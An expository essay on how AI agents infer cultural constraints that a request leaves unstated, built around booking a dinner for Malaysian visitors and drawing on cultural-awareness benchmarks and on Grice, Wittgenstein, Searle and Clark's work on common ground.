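# Inferring Unstated Cultural Constraints When Carrying Out a Task for Someone

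## What an unstated cultural constraint is

An unstated cultural constraint is a condition that a community's practices place on how someone may carry out a task, and that the request does not mention. People leave out such conditions whenever they ask for help, mostly without noticing, because they count on the helper to share enough background to fill them in. Linguists call this shared background common ground. A human assistant who has looked after the same clients for years knows which of them does not drink and which expects to be addressed by his full title. A language model given the same task has only the request, whatever it can find in the inbox and calendar, and what it learned in training.

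For example, a user at a company tells an AI agent, "Book dinner for our visitors from Kuala Lumpur, send the invitation and order a gift." The agent can read the user's mail and calendar and can buy from a shop. One visitor signs emails with the title "Datuk". The user's calendar has a note to keep an hour free for one guest's Friday prayers. The guests come from Malay Muslim and Chinese Malaysian families. The shop is selling a handsome desk clock at a discount.

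Each part of the errand involves a different kind of rule. Dinner involves dietary law. Muslims who keep halal rules avoid pork and alcohol, so a restaurant famous for its ribs would leave some guests with little to eat. The invitation has to be in the right register, the variety of language that fits a situation and a relationship. Oxford Business Group's *Title matters* explains that in Malaysia's federal system of honours, Datuk ranks below Tun and Tan Sri, and the wife of a Datuk is a Datin. An invitation that includes spouses may therefore need a second title. The gift involves a taboo, a prohibition whose breach offends people or, as they see it, brings harm. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, list a clock as a bad gift in China because giving one recalls a phrase about "sending off to the end".

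Knowing that visitors come from Malaysia settles none of these questions. According to the key findings of the 2020 census, published in the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Penemuan Utama Banci Penduduk dan Perumahan Malaysia 2020* (2022), 63.5% of the country's people are Muslim. In Kuala Lumpur the share is 45.3%, with 32.3% Buddhist, 8.2% Hindu and 6.4% Christian. In Putrajaya, the administrative capital a short drive to the south, 97.2% are Muslim, and in Sarawak, on Borneo, half the population is Christian. If four visitors were picked at random from the residents of Kuala Lumpur, the chance that all four were Muslim would be about 4% (0.453⁴) and the chance that none were would be about 9% (0.547⁴), so about 87% of such groups would include both Muslims and non-Muslims. Real delegations are not random draws, since colleagues and relatives tend to resemble one another, but the name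 of the city still gives an agent no good reason to plan for a single set of rules.

The title does not help with the menu either. Caproasia, a trade site, gives "Datuk Ahmad" and "Datuk Tan" as model greetings, and Ahmad is a common Muslim name while Tan is a Chinese one. The agent can learn from the signature how to address the guest, which is useful because the same title takes different forms in different Malaysian states. In Tatler Asia, Tunku Dara advises anyone unsure of a person's rank to use "Dato" or "Datuk", but the agent does not need that fallback when the guest has spelled out the title.

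Qiu and colleagues defined norms by country, which they acknowledge can hide regional, social and demographic differences. To reduce this problem, they removed norms that people within a country disagree about a lot. This makes the test items cleaner, but it also removes much of what makes the dinner hard.

### Agent, constraint, cue, affected person

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as search, email, calendars or shops. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on a mistake before the user has a chance to correct it. If a chatbot suggests the clock, the user can still decide against it, but an agent may already have bought it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the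 Model Spec*, the company's rules for its own models cover underspecified instructions, especially in agentic work, where it expects a model to fill in details itself and carefully control real-world side effects.

The constraint comes from a community's norms, which Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reading the Room* as shared standards of acceptable behaviour that a group upholds by sanctioning people who break them. Groups often leave their norms partly unspoken, and some norms have no bearing on anyone's material welfare. For example, nobody is materially worse off for owning a clock, so an agent could reason carefully about the guests' interests and never arrive at the rule. It has to know the rule already or look it up. The sanctions are also hard to read, because they can take the form of silence, avoidance or less cooperation. After a bad gift, the shop confirms the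 order, the visitors say thank you, and the user may never learn why the next meeting went coolly.

The constraint comes from the practices of the person the task affects. In some tests that person is the user. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, checked whether models give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit according to where the user seems to come from. In the dinner errand the task affects the guests, and the user's own background is misleading.

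A cue is information available during the task that is evidence of a constraint. Miao and colleagues planted cues such as a purchase at Fnac.com or a phone number written 01 23 45 67 89, either of which suggests a French user. Cues vary widely in strength. "Kuala Lumpur" is weak evidence about what any one guest eats, while the prayer note is good evidence about one guest but little evidence about the others.

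A helper can fairly be blamed for missing a constraint only if the evidence for it was good enough, and tests set that bar differently. *CCBENCH* (2026), which uses health queries and background conversations, strictly counts a person's stance towards a norm as inferable only if the conversation alone supports a confident judgement, however likely the guess might seem to someone who knows the group. By that standard, even the prayer note is not quite enough to infer a constraint on food, since it shows that a guest prays but not what he eats, though most hosts would act on it anyway. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, took a more practical approach. They turned 1,636 cultural norms into social scenarios and had a model attempt each one without seeing the norm. If the model could not work out the norm, or if the text gave it away, other models rewrote the scenario, which was discarded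 if repeated attempts failed. This guards against scenarios that nobody could solve, but it is also likely to remove cues that people would catch and models reliably miss, because a scenario is kept only if a model eventually solves it.

### Preferences, laws, safety limits and instructions

Plenty of other things restrict how an agent should do a job, and some of them look much like cultural constraints.

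A personal preference, such as a guest's dislike of mushrooms, belongs to one person, and nobody else minds much if it goes unmet. A cultural constraint, such as a guest's refusal of pork because of her religion, is a rule shared by a community. How strictly a person keeps such a rule is partly personal and partly shared. One Muslim guest may be content with grilled fish in a restaurant that also serves wine, while another may want a kitchen with halal certification. Because people interpret their community's rules differently, a guest's own word should take priority over anything the agent has inferred about the group. Models have trouble separating shared rules from personal preferences. Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer model among models that enforced one invented rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and that also had a few quirks they didn't enforce. The newcomers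 copied the quirks along with the rule.

A state enforces its laws on everyone in its territory, whereas dietary law is religious and binds believers wherever they eat. Alcohol in Iran is subject to both. Qiu and colleagues point out that wine is a respectful gift in China but an unsuitable one in Iran, where alcohol is prohibited. An agent could get this right by knowing either the statute or the religious practice behind it. Which one it relied on matters only when the Iranian guest is dining in Paris, where the statute no longer applies but the practice may.

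Safety limits guard against harm that almost anyone would recognise. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) covers a closely related subject, testing agents on requirements that users expect but don't state. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space is not meant to include active projects or files without a backup. But the paper's four categories are implicit reasoning, catastrophic risk, privacy and security, and accessibility, and none of these is cultural. Its test for an irreversible action is whether a reasonable person would ever intend it. That test works for deleted files but fails for the clock, because a reasonable person from Oslo would send one. The prayer note is a borderline case. If the agent forwards it to the restaurant to explain a request about the menu, it discloses a named guest's religion to strangers. That is a privacy problem nearly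 everywhere, though how much the guest minds will depend partly on the community and on who else is at the table.

Stated instructions are the last category. If the user had written "somewhere halal", there would be nothing to infer about the restaurant. Wynn and colleagues likewise note that putting their invented rules in the prompt would reduce the task to following instructions. "Make sure everyone can eat" is half-stated, because the user names the condition but not what it requires. If the user asks for the clock outright, the instruction conflicts with an unstated constraint. Qiu and colleagues tested this case with a user who asks for a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. They also tested a case in which the user asks only for a gift, but the shop page lists only clocks. The dinner errand is closer to the second case, because nobody wants a clock in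 particular and the clock is just available and cheap.

### Four steps from cue to action

To satisfy an unstated cultural constraint by inference, an agent has to notice the cue, identify the community or practice it points to, know the rule, and apply it when acting. These verbs refer to behaviour. For example, an agent has noticed a cue if the cue changes what it writes or does next, regardless of what happens inside the model.

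Failures of noticing are the easiest to miss. The agent reads the email thread to find the dates and headcount, then sends an invitation that greets the Datuk by first name, even though the title appeared in the thread.

Identification goes wrong in a different way. The agent notices the prayer note but concludes that the whole party is Muslim. The restaurant may turn out fine, but the agent has stopped considering who the guests are, so it has no reason to think about Chinese taboos at the gift shop. One mistaken inference can produce both a false alarm (a rule imposed on people who do not follow it) and a miss.

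The agent can also identify the guests correctly but not know the rule. For example, it might mistake the title "Datuk" for a given name and write "Dear Mr Datuk", or not know about the taboo against giving clocks as gifts.

A failure to apply looks the strangest from outside. The agent's own plan contains the line "some guests keep halal", and it then books the best-rated steakhouse within walking distance, because the booking tool sorts by rating and distance and the line in the plan never became a search filter. Miao and colleagues found a gap of this sort in a much simpler setting, where models could name the user's country and still answer in the wrong units. Their formula for the ideal answer shows where the gap lies:

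P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) · P(B | X)

X is the conversation, B is a possible cultural background of the user, and y is the answer. P(B | X) is the probability of each background given the conversation, and it covers noticing and identifying. P(y | X, B) is the probability of an answer once the background is fixed, and it covers knowing and applying. A model can be very good at estimating one and poor at estimating the other.

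The formula works better for a thermometer than for a group dinner because it assumes one user with one background and weights the possibilities by how likely they are. At a dinner, the guests' different backgrounds all apply at once, and a restaurant that suits the majority still fails the others. The agent needs to find a choice that each guest can accept.

The result can also come out right without all four steps. An agent that copies "Datuk" from the signature into the salutation uses the correct title without knowing anything about Malaysian honours. Another agent picks a vegetarian restaurant because it is next door, and happens to please everybody. A good outcome is therefore fairly weak evidence that the steps worked, and a bad one does not show which step failed.

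### Why the cue may be far from the action

At any moment, an agent can use only what is in its context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The context starts with the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. The rest is added as the agent receives tool results, such as an email thread, a week of calendar entries or a page of products from a shop. Many agents keep only a file name, a link or a saved query until they need the material itself, as Anthropic explains. The prayer note therefore enters the context only if the agent has some reason to open the calendar. Some agents also write notes to a memory file and read them back later.

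The agent might read the signature at its second step, while looking for dates, write the invitation at the fifteenth, and pay for the gift at the thirtieth, after pages of restaurant reviews and product listings. Anthropic reports that models' recall gradually becomes less accurate as the context grows. When the context is nearly full, the software may replace the history with a summary, and Anthropic's engineers warn that an overly aggressive summary can lose subtle details whose importance only becomes apparent later. "Visit confirmed, six guests, arriving Tuesday" would be a good summary of the thread for almost any purpose except writing to the guests, because it omits the title in the signature. Dividing the work among several agents can cause the same problem. A helper agent that searches the mail often returns only a digest of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the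 agent that buys the gift may never have seen the guest list.

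## Whether a speaker means what goes unsaid

Suppose the agent books the restaurant famous for its ribs, and a visitor who doesn't eat pork goes hungry. The user may complain that this was not what he meant, but he never mentioned pork and may not have been thinking about it, so it is not obvious that he meant anything about it. If an unstated constraint is part of what a speaker means, a helper gets it right by working out what the speaker had in mind. If it is something else, such as a condition the speaker would accept once someone pointed it out, or something the host owes the guest, a helper could understand the speaker perfectly and still book the wrong place.

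### What Grice's theory covers

The best-known theory of unspoken meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he starts from the observation that people who talk to each other are usually cooperating, and expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. He calls this the cooperative principle, and lists more specific maxims under it: give enough information but not too much, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. An implicature is something a speaker means without saying it, which the hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so he implicates that it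 is open, or at least may be.

Grice sets three conditions for an implicature. The hearer can presume that the speaker is cooperating, the speaker's words fit that presumption only if he holds the unspoken thought, and the speaker thinks the hearer can work this out. "Book dinner for our visitors" meets all three if the unspoken thought is that the visitors should be able to eat the food, because asking for dinner would otherwise have little point. "No pork" fails the second condition, because a user who has never thought about pork can make the same request and still be cooperating.

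A helper who reasons strictly from Grice's maxim about giving enough information could even take the user's silence as a sign that there are no restrictions. A cooperative user who knew that a guest avoided pork, and who thought the helper didn't know, would have mentioned it. The helper would be wrong if the user forgot, never knew, or assumed they both knew. The prayer note in the calendar makes the silence harder to interpret, since the user may or may not be counting on the helper to have read it.

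Grice also gives a test for recognising implicatures, which is whether the speaker can cancel them without contradicting himself. The passer-by can say, "There's a garage round the corner, but it's shut today." The user can likewise say, "Book dinner for our visitors from Kuala Lumpur. Pork is fine, by the way," so the halal condition passes the test. But passing shows only that the condition was not part of the literal meaning of the request. The user might be withdrawing a condition he had meant. He might equally be passing on a fact, because he has eaten ribs with all of these people before. In that case he still means what he meant all along, a dinner they can eat, and the agent now knows more about what they eat. Or he might be heading off a worry that he never had but expects a careful helper to have.

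Linguists disagree about how reliable the test is. Bottyan argues that cancellability is the only practical criterion among the six properties Grice lists, while Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, warns that none of the usual properties is a fail-safe test. The dinner example supports Allott's caution. It also shows, as the garage example doesn't, that the user may be wrong. If the user says pork is fine and one guest keeps halal, that guest still can't eat it, even though the user has withdrawn anything he might have meant about pork.

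Some of Grice's other examples fit the errand better than implicature does. To show that talk is one kind of rational cooperation among others, he described expectations that arise without any talk. A man mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. Someone baking a cake expects to be handed sugar, not salt. A helper who passes the salt has failed to see what the job needs, but he hasn't misread a remark, since nobody made one. Booking a restaurant where a guest can't eat looks much more like this mistake than like misunderstanding a hint.

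Relevance theory, developed by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, is the main rival account of how hearers fill in what speakers leave out. Allott explains that Grice aimed to show how implicatures could arise in principle, whereas later linguists have tried to model how hearers actually derive them, which requires a procedure that a mind can run. Sperber and Wilson replace Grice's maxims and cooperative principle with a single principle of relevance. They count an interpretation as more relevant the more it usefully changes what the hearer believes and the less effort it takes to reach. The hearer tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough.

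The stopping rule affects how a helper interprets the dinner request. A helper from Oslo first thinks of "a table at a well-reviewed place near the office", which seems good enough, so he stops there without considering pork. A helper who grew up in Kuala Lumpur may think of halal restaurants straight away. Both have followed the procedure, and nothing in it would alert the helper from Oslo to the question of pork. Still, relevance theorists agree with Grice that the hearer is looking for what the speaker intended to communicate. If the user intended nothing about pork, a quicker way to infer his intentions won't reveal that constraint.

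### Conditions nobody had in mind

In a note to section 70 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone tells a helper, "Shew the children a game." The helper teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the exclusion of dice must have come before the speaker's mind when he gave the order. Surely it need not have, yet the complaint is fair. In sections 692 and 693, Wittgenstein makes the general point that a person can correctly say he meant someone to do a certain thing in a certain case even if he never thought of that case, because meaning something is not the same as thinking of it.

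Wittgenstein explains what makes the complaint true when he discusses a pupil who has learned to add 2 repeatedly but, on reaching 1000, goes on with 1004 and 1008. The teacher protests that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should come next. Wittgenstein accepts this but takes it to mean that the teacher would have said 1002 if someone had asked him at the time. Similarly, a man can truly say that he would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water, even if he wasn't thinking about a rescue. Wittgenstein adds in section 684 that we still learn something about the past from such a conditional.

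Conditionals like these hold because of people's training and the customs they live among. Wittgenstein says that a person goes by a signpost only insofar as there is a regular use of signposts. By the same reasoning, the person who wanted a game for the children meant to exclude dice because he lives among people who don't teach small children to gamble. A user who has never shared a meal with anyone who keeps halal has no comparable training about pork. So on Wittgenstein's account, a speaker can mean something about a case he never considered, but only if he has learned the relevant practice.

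In a passage quoted in *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002), John Searle points out that a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver the meal to his house, encase the steak in concrete or spread it over his head. Recanati credits Searle with showing that such assumptions have no definite number and that changing them changes what would count as carrying out the order. "Cut the grass" normally calls for a mower, but at a firm that sells lawn in strips it might call for a blade. Recanati also credits him with showing that nobody can spell out all the assumptions, because the words that state one depend on others. A user who writes "somewhere halal" has still not said whether the kitchen needs a certificate, whether other diners may drink wine, or that the place should be open that night.

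Searle concluded that what he calls the Background consists of capacities, habits and know-how rather than unspoken beliefs. It is non-representational, meaning that it has no content that could be true or false. One argument often given for this view is a regress. If a thought needs a background to determine what would satisfy it, and that background consists of further thoughts, then those thoughts need a background too, and so on without end. Schmitz (2013), in *Social Rules and the Social Background*, notes that Searle denies relying on this argument, though the Background would stop the regress. Searle's example is a baseball player who hits the ball and runs to first base. The player acts from habit, without consulting a rule even unconsciously, and his habits fit the rules because he acquired them in a game that has those rules. A host in Kuala Lumpur who orders chicken for a mixed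 table, without a thought about dietary law, may be acting in much the same way.

Recanati and Schmitz both object to this. Recanati argues that although the customer doesn't say he wants the meal on the table in front of him, this is obvious to both him and the waiter, and is "clearly part of what is meant". On his view the order is determinate even though its words are not, since an order to slice the grass is different from an order to mow it. Schmitz objects that an assumption without content is hard to make sense of, as Searle himself saw, and that talk of capacities only raises the question of what they are capacities to do. If capacities show up in conscious, intentional acts, as musical skill does in playing, it is also unclear why they should be called non-intentional. Schmitz would give the Background non-conceptual content.

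For the dinner it matters less who is right about this than whose background counts. Almost everyone who walks into a restaurant shares the assumption about concrete. The user and the guest don't share their assumptions about pork. Schmitz explains that for Searle different backgrounds determine different conditions of satisfaction, and that the Background is inside the individual's skull. If the user's background decides what would satisfy his request, and dinner with colleagues has always meant ribs to him, then the ribs restaurant satisfies it. (An agent, of course, has no habits of eating at all. Beyer (2015), in *Meaning, Context, and Background*, replies to Searle that competent speakers who lack the relevant background are not shut out of the meaning, which would at least leave room for an agent to understand the steak order.)

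In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students question what everyone takes for granted. Harvey (2012), in *Researching the Real World*, reprints several of the exchanges. A woman told a student in her car pool that she'd had a flat tyre, and the student asked what she meant. She was stunned, then hostile, and replied that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. Another person asked how a student's girlfriend was feeling. When the student asked whether he meant physically or mentally, he repeated the question and soon told the student to skip it. A third said "How are you?" and lost his temper when the student asked whether he meant health, finances, school work or peace of mind.

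The exchange about the girlfriend is the most useful here. If the man had meant one or the other, he could have answered in a word. Perhaps he had nothing more specific in mind, though he may just have been too annoyed to answer. Garfinkel regarded these exercises as demonstrations, not experiments, and a handful of anecdotes can't show how often people react this way. They do show speakers holding the hearer responsible for filling in the rest, as when the man insisted, "You know what I mean." An agent that asked whether the restaurant should serve food would deserve the same response. Asking whether any guest keeps halal is different, because a user can't assume that everyone knows the answer.

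Too much care can also be a breach, as when someone uses at home the formality that suits an invitation to a Datuk. Quality Research International, which publishes Harvey's guide, describes another of Garfinkel's exercises, in which students had to be polite and circumspect with their families, use formal address and speak only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 could not do it. Some of the other students' families were bewildered or angry and asked the students whether they were ill, and one sister said afterwards, "We're not rats, you know."

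### Two accounts of what the helper is looking for

Intention recovery extends Grice's picture of the hearer to a helper. Its argument runs like this:

1. To carry out a request correctly is to do what the speaker meant by it.
2. What the speaker meant depends on the intentions he had when he spoke.
3. A helper who shares enough background with the speaker can work out those intentions from the words and the situation.
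4. So an unstated condition belongs to the task if the speaker intended it, and the helper gets it right by working out that he did.

This describes some requests very well. Enfield, in *Common ground as a resource for social affiliation*, recorded a woman in a Lao village calling from a kitchen verandah for someone to turn off the water. A man inside the house flicked the wall switch that controls the pump outside. A stranger would have looked for a tap. The woman had a definite intention, she knew the neighbours indoors were familiar with the switch, and one of them did what she intended.

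The dice are harder for this account, because of its second premise. If intentions are thoughts, the speaker had none about dice. A defender can say that intentions include whatever the speaker was disposed to answer, but that goes most of the way to the other account, hypothetical endorsement:

1. A speaker can be committed to a condition that never crossed his mind.
2. What he is committed to is what he would have said if someone had put the condition to him.
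3. Helpers often can't ask, and would be tiresome if they asked about everything.
4. So a helper should keep to the conditions that the speaker would accept if asked, as far as the helper can judge.

Here too the problem is the second premise, which assumes that the speaker already has an answer. Wittgenstein's reading of "I already knew" is the best support for this account, but he also gives reasons to doubt it. In section 76 he says that if someone drew a sharp boundary around the concept of a game, he could not recognise it as the one he himself had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one at all. He also asks whether a man who explains which of two things he had been thinking of is observing a connection or making it, and suggests that it may be both. A user who is asked "Does the kitchen need a certificate?" may be making up his mind on the spot, and the wording might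 sway him. If so, the helper has no prior answer to get right, and any sensible choice should count as faithful to the user.

The premise also leaves open how much the speaker knows when he answers. Wittgenstein's teacher answers with the knowledge he had when he made the request. Another speaker might be told the relevant facts before being asked. Only the teacher's kind of answer describes the speaker's state of mind at the time of the request.

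### A user who does not know, and one who does not care

Suppose a colleague put the prayer note in the calendar and the user never read it, so he doesn't know that one guest keeps halal. He then has no intention about pork, and even a helper who could read his mind would find no reason there not to book the ribs restaurant. A defender of intention recovery can reply that he did intend a dinner his guests could eat, and that this intention, combined with the fact about the guest, leads to a halal restaurant. That is good reasoning, and probably how a good assistant would think, but it depends on a fact about the guest that the user doesn't know.

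Hypothetical endorsement gives different results depending on what the user is told. If asked without explanation whether the restaurant must avoid pork, he would say no, but he would say "of course" if first told that a guest keeps halal. The informed answer is the right one for the guest, but someone has to choose which facts to give the user. He may change his mind again if he also hears that the halal restaurant costs twice as much and is forty minutes away.

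A user may also assume a constraint that doesn't exist. Suppose he believes that all Malaysians are Muslim and so assumes that nobody will want wine. A helper who follows that assumption will book a restaurant that serves no alcohol. A helper who works out what the user would want if he knew who was coming will avoid the mistake.

A user might know that the guest keeps halal and not care. If asked, he would say the guest can have a salad. He has no unstated intention to accommodate the guest's diet, and more information wouldn't change his answer. On both accounts, then, the ribs restaurant is a correct booking.

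Some people will accept that result. The agent works for the user, the guest is free to stay away, and a host's manners are his own affair. On this view there is no constraint here at all, only a rude host. The alternative is to say that the constraint comes from the guest:

1. Someone who accepts an invitation to dinner has a claim on whoever arranges it that there should be food he can eat.
2. The claim rests on the invitation and on his own practice, and neither depends on what the host knows or cares about.
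3. The agent is arranging the dinner.
4. So the condition applies to the agent's task, although the user neither meant it nor would endorse it.

The first premise is the one open to dispute, and its strength varies by case. It is very strong if the kitchen cooks its rice in lard and nobody tells the guest, because he would then break his own law without knowing it, and a host hardly seems entitled to arrange that. It is weaker if the menu has one plain dish that he can safely order. It is weaker still for the clock, since nobody has much of a claim to a well-chosen present. The case against the clock rests mainly on the user's wish to please his visitors and is much weaker without that wish, though a guest who takes the omen seriously might disagree.

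None of the theories of communication could account for this claim, because the guest is not a party to the conversation between user and agent. Grice allows that two people mending a car may have conflicting aims, but his example involves no third person. The guest's claim doesn't settle how far an agent may go against its user. The agent might book the restaurant the user insists on and describe the menu in the invitation, so that the guest can decide for himself. The claim does affect whose answer a test should treat as correct, since the indifferent user would approve the ribs and the guest would not. It also explains why it was odd to try to cancel the constraint. The user can take back anything he meant, but if the constraint rests on the guest's claim, only the guest can settle the matter by saying "pork is fine".

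## How people work out what background they share

A user who leaves "no pork" out of his request may be assuming that the helper has read the prayer note in the calendar. This is reasonable only if the helper has read it and the user has some reason to think so. Common ground is what a group of people think they share and think they know they share. Most of the difficulty with this definition has come from the requirement about knowing.

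### Two definitions of common ground

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, show why two people can know the same thing and still misunderstand each other. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* that night, and discuss it. A later edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. Now suppose Bob has also seen the correction and circled it in red, and Ann has found his circle. Both know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob doesn't know that Ann has seen the late edition, so he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*. In a further version, Ann marks the correction herself and secretly watches Bob find her mark, and Bob can still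 misunderstand her question. Clark and Marshall show how to build such a case however many layers of knowledge Ann and Bob already have.

Their recipe suggests a definition with no last line. A proposition p is common ground for a group if:

1. every member believes p;
2. every member believes that every member believes p;
3. every member believes that every member believes that every member believes p;

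and so on for ever. This is the iterated definition. ("Believes" is shorthand here, since people can also share what they know, see or merely assume.)

Nobody can check an endless list in the few seconds it takes to ask about a film. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox. One way out is to stop early, which they concede would seldom fail, because if the fourth line holds, the rest very probably do too. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark objects that even four lines are too many. With n people, the first line contains n statements, the second n², and so on, so four lines contain 30 statements for two people and over 11,000 for ten. These totals include statements such as "Ann believes that Ann believes p", which nobody would bother to check. Without them, two people need only eight statements, four of them Ann's, but ten people still need 8,200. The number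 of statements is therefore a strong argument against checking four lines in a tour party but a weak one for a couple, though neither could check an endless list.

The philosopher David Lewis had already offered a definition that avoids the endless list. On his shared-basis definition, p is common ground for a group if there is some basis b such that:

1. every member believes that b holds;
2. b indicates to every member that every member believes that b holds;
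3. b indicates to every member that p.

Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, illustrates this with a day at the beach when he and his son are looking at a conch shell. Both see the scene, and it shows each of them that the other sees it and that there is a shell between them. Neither has to establish anything more. Every line of the iterated definition can be derived from this, but Lewis described those lines as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". This is why Clark and Marshall thought people could manage with a shared basis but not with the list. A person can look for one good piece of evidence, such as an occasion when both people and the thing in question were openly present together.

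Clark also accepts a third, reflexive definition, which omits the basis and requires only that the members believe p and believe this very statement. He considers this state of mind possible, but the definition less fundamental, because it allows unjustified beliefs. Suppose Clark and his son both believe it is common ground that Clark will be home at six. They agree only by luck if Clark believes this because of a note he left, which his son never read, and his son believes it because of a different note, which never reached Clark.

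The prayer note can fail as shared background in a similar way. If the user wrote it and his assistant has read it, the first of Lewis's conditions holds. The second fails unless the note, or something about how they use the calendar, shows the user that she has read it. Going through the week together on Monday morning would be an excellent basis, whereas her access to the calendar is a poor one.

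Culture causes difficulty with the third condition, because the same basis can indicate different things to different people. An assistant from Kuala Lumpur and a user from Oslo may read the note together, and the assistant will conclude that someone needs halal food while the user concludes that someone is busy on Friday. Both may then assume that they have understood the same thing. Clark allows for such mismatches. On the beach, he might believe that he and his son both take the shell for a snail's, and discover his mistake only when he later mentioned the snail shell and his son asked, "What snail shell?" The user and his assistant might not discover theirs until they reached the restaurant.

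### Communal and personal common ground

People who have done things together have personal common ground, which rests on particular events and can grow very quickly. In an experiment reported in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one person repeatedly described a set of abstract figures to another. One pair needed 54 words and six turns of talk to get past a figure on the first trial, 11 words and two turns on the third, and four words and two turns on the sixth. A phrase like "the ice skater" had come to stand for a shape that most people would struggle to describe.

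The person describing the figures then got a new partner, who had seen and heard all, some or none of the earlier conversations. According to the summary in *Do You Know What I Know?* (2016), speakers used the fewest words with people who had sat beside them as silent participants, slightly more with people who had watched everything on a monitor, and the most with people who had waited outside and with overhearers, who had heard every word but couldn't see the figures. In an earlier experiment by Schober and Clark, overhearers understood less than the person being spoken to, even though they could pause and replay the recording.

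An agent reading a user's mail is in much the same position as those overhearers. It has all the words but may not know what they refer to. If an old thread contains "same place as last time, but without the Hendrik problem", the agent may not know which restaurant to book or what to avoid there.

Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community. Clark defines a cultural community as people who share expertise that others lack, where expertise includes facts, customs, skills and norms. Ophthalmologists, New Zealanders, Presbyterians and stamp collectors are all cultural communities. Everyone belongs to many communities, and many are nested. When someone from San Francisco meets someone from Los Angeles, they can take for granted what Californians know, but not what San Franciscans know. Communal common ground includes when to arrive at a party, what to talk about there, and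 how a restaurant meal normally goes, which Clark points out may be very different in Korea and America.

What a person can infer from someone's membership in a group depends on whether he is a member too. Clark distinguishes inside information, the particular things that members assume other members know, from outside information, which is an outsider's idea of what kinds of things members know. When Clark meets Ann, a New Zealander, they can both assume that she knows the name of her prime minister and the price of petrol in New Zealand, but they can't both assume that he does. If they discover that they both love classical music, they can talk about Mozart and minor keys without explaining either.

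A host with only outside information knows that his Muslim guests follow rules about food, but he may not know that the rules can cover the gelatine in a dessert. If he has eaten with one of the guests ten times, he also knows from their personal common ground whether that guest minds wine on the table, which he could not learn from any amount of knowledge about Malaysian Muslims.

### How people place a stranger

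Sometimes people announce a shared community. In one of Clark's examples, Ken introduces Desmond to Julia as a visitor from Singapore who, like her, loves to ski, and Julia asks him where he skis. People can also ask about shared background, as when a visitor to London asks a passer-by, "Are you from around here?" before asking the way to the British Museum. Otherwise, they rely on observation and luck. Accent, age and clothes all suggest something about a person's background, and Clark once started a conversation with a new colleague because there was a book of Mozart sonatas on the man's piano.

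An accent alone can change what people say. In a 1968 study, Kingsbury asked people on the street in Boston for directions. They gave fuller directions when he first said "I'm from out of town" than when he only asked the question. When he left those words out but asked in a rural Missouri accent, the directions were much like those given to a self-declared visitor. People had placed the speaker by his accent, guessed what he wouldn't know and adjusted their answers within a few seconds, without being asked to.

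Isaacs and Clark (1987) studied the same process in a longer exchange. They paired people who had lived in New York with people who had never been there, and had them sort pictures of the city's landmarks by talking about them. According to Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Respect the code*, people could tell from a handful of remarks whether a new partner knew the city, and they changed their descriptions to suit. "Rockefeller Center" is enough between New Yorkers, but someone who has never been there needs to hear what the building looks like. The way a partner talks is therefore a cue, and people keep getting such cues for as long as the conversation lasts. An agent that receives one request and then works alone for an hour gets no further cues of this kind from the user, though it may get similar ones from the guests' emails.

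Hawkins and colleagues tested how little it takes for people to treat a group as sharing a language. They put 132 people into groups of four and labelled each group red or blue at random. Participants described the same four abstract figures to each of the three others in their group, then wrote descriptions for two strangers, one from each colour. They used an average of 8.9 words for the stranger from the other colour and 8.0 for the one from their own. A difference this small is about what one would expect, since the communities were half an hour old and based only on a colour label. When other people later tried to match the descriptions to the figures, the ones meant for outsiders were slightly easier to use.

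Robert Krauss and Susan Fussell point out that this kind of inference is uncertain at two stages. The cue may suggest the wrong category, as when a man with a Missouri accent has lived in Boston for twenty years. Even when the category is right, the person may lack the knowledge it suggests, since plenty of people born in Boston couldn't direct anyone across it. Inferences from the prayer note are uncertain at both stages.

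People can be very good at judging what members of their own group know. Fussell and Krauss showed students at Columbia University pictures of 15 public figures and asked how many other Columbia students would recognise each one. According to Clark's account of the study, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the share of students who could name the faces, which ranged from 93% for Woody Allen to none for the financier T. Boone Pickens. Each student's estimates leaned towards what that student knew. About half could name Alexander Haig, a general, and they thought him much more recognisable than the other half did. The test was also fairly easy, because the students belonged to the group they were judging. A host estimating what a stranger's religion requires lacks that experience of the group, and his own habits are a worse guide.

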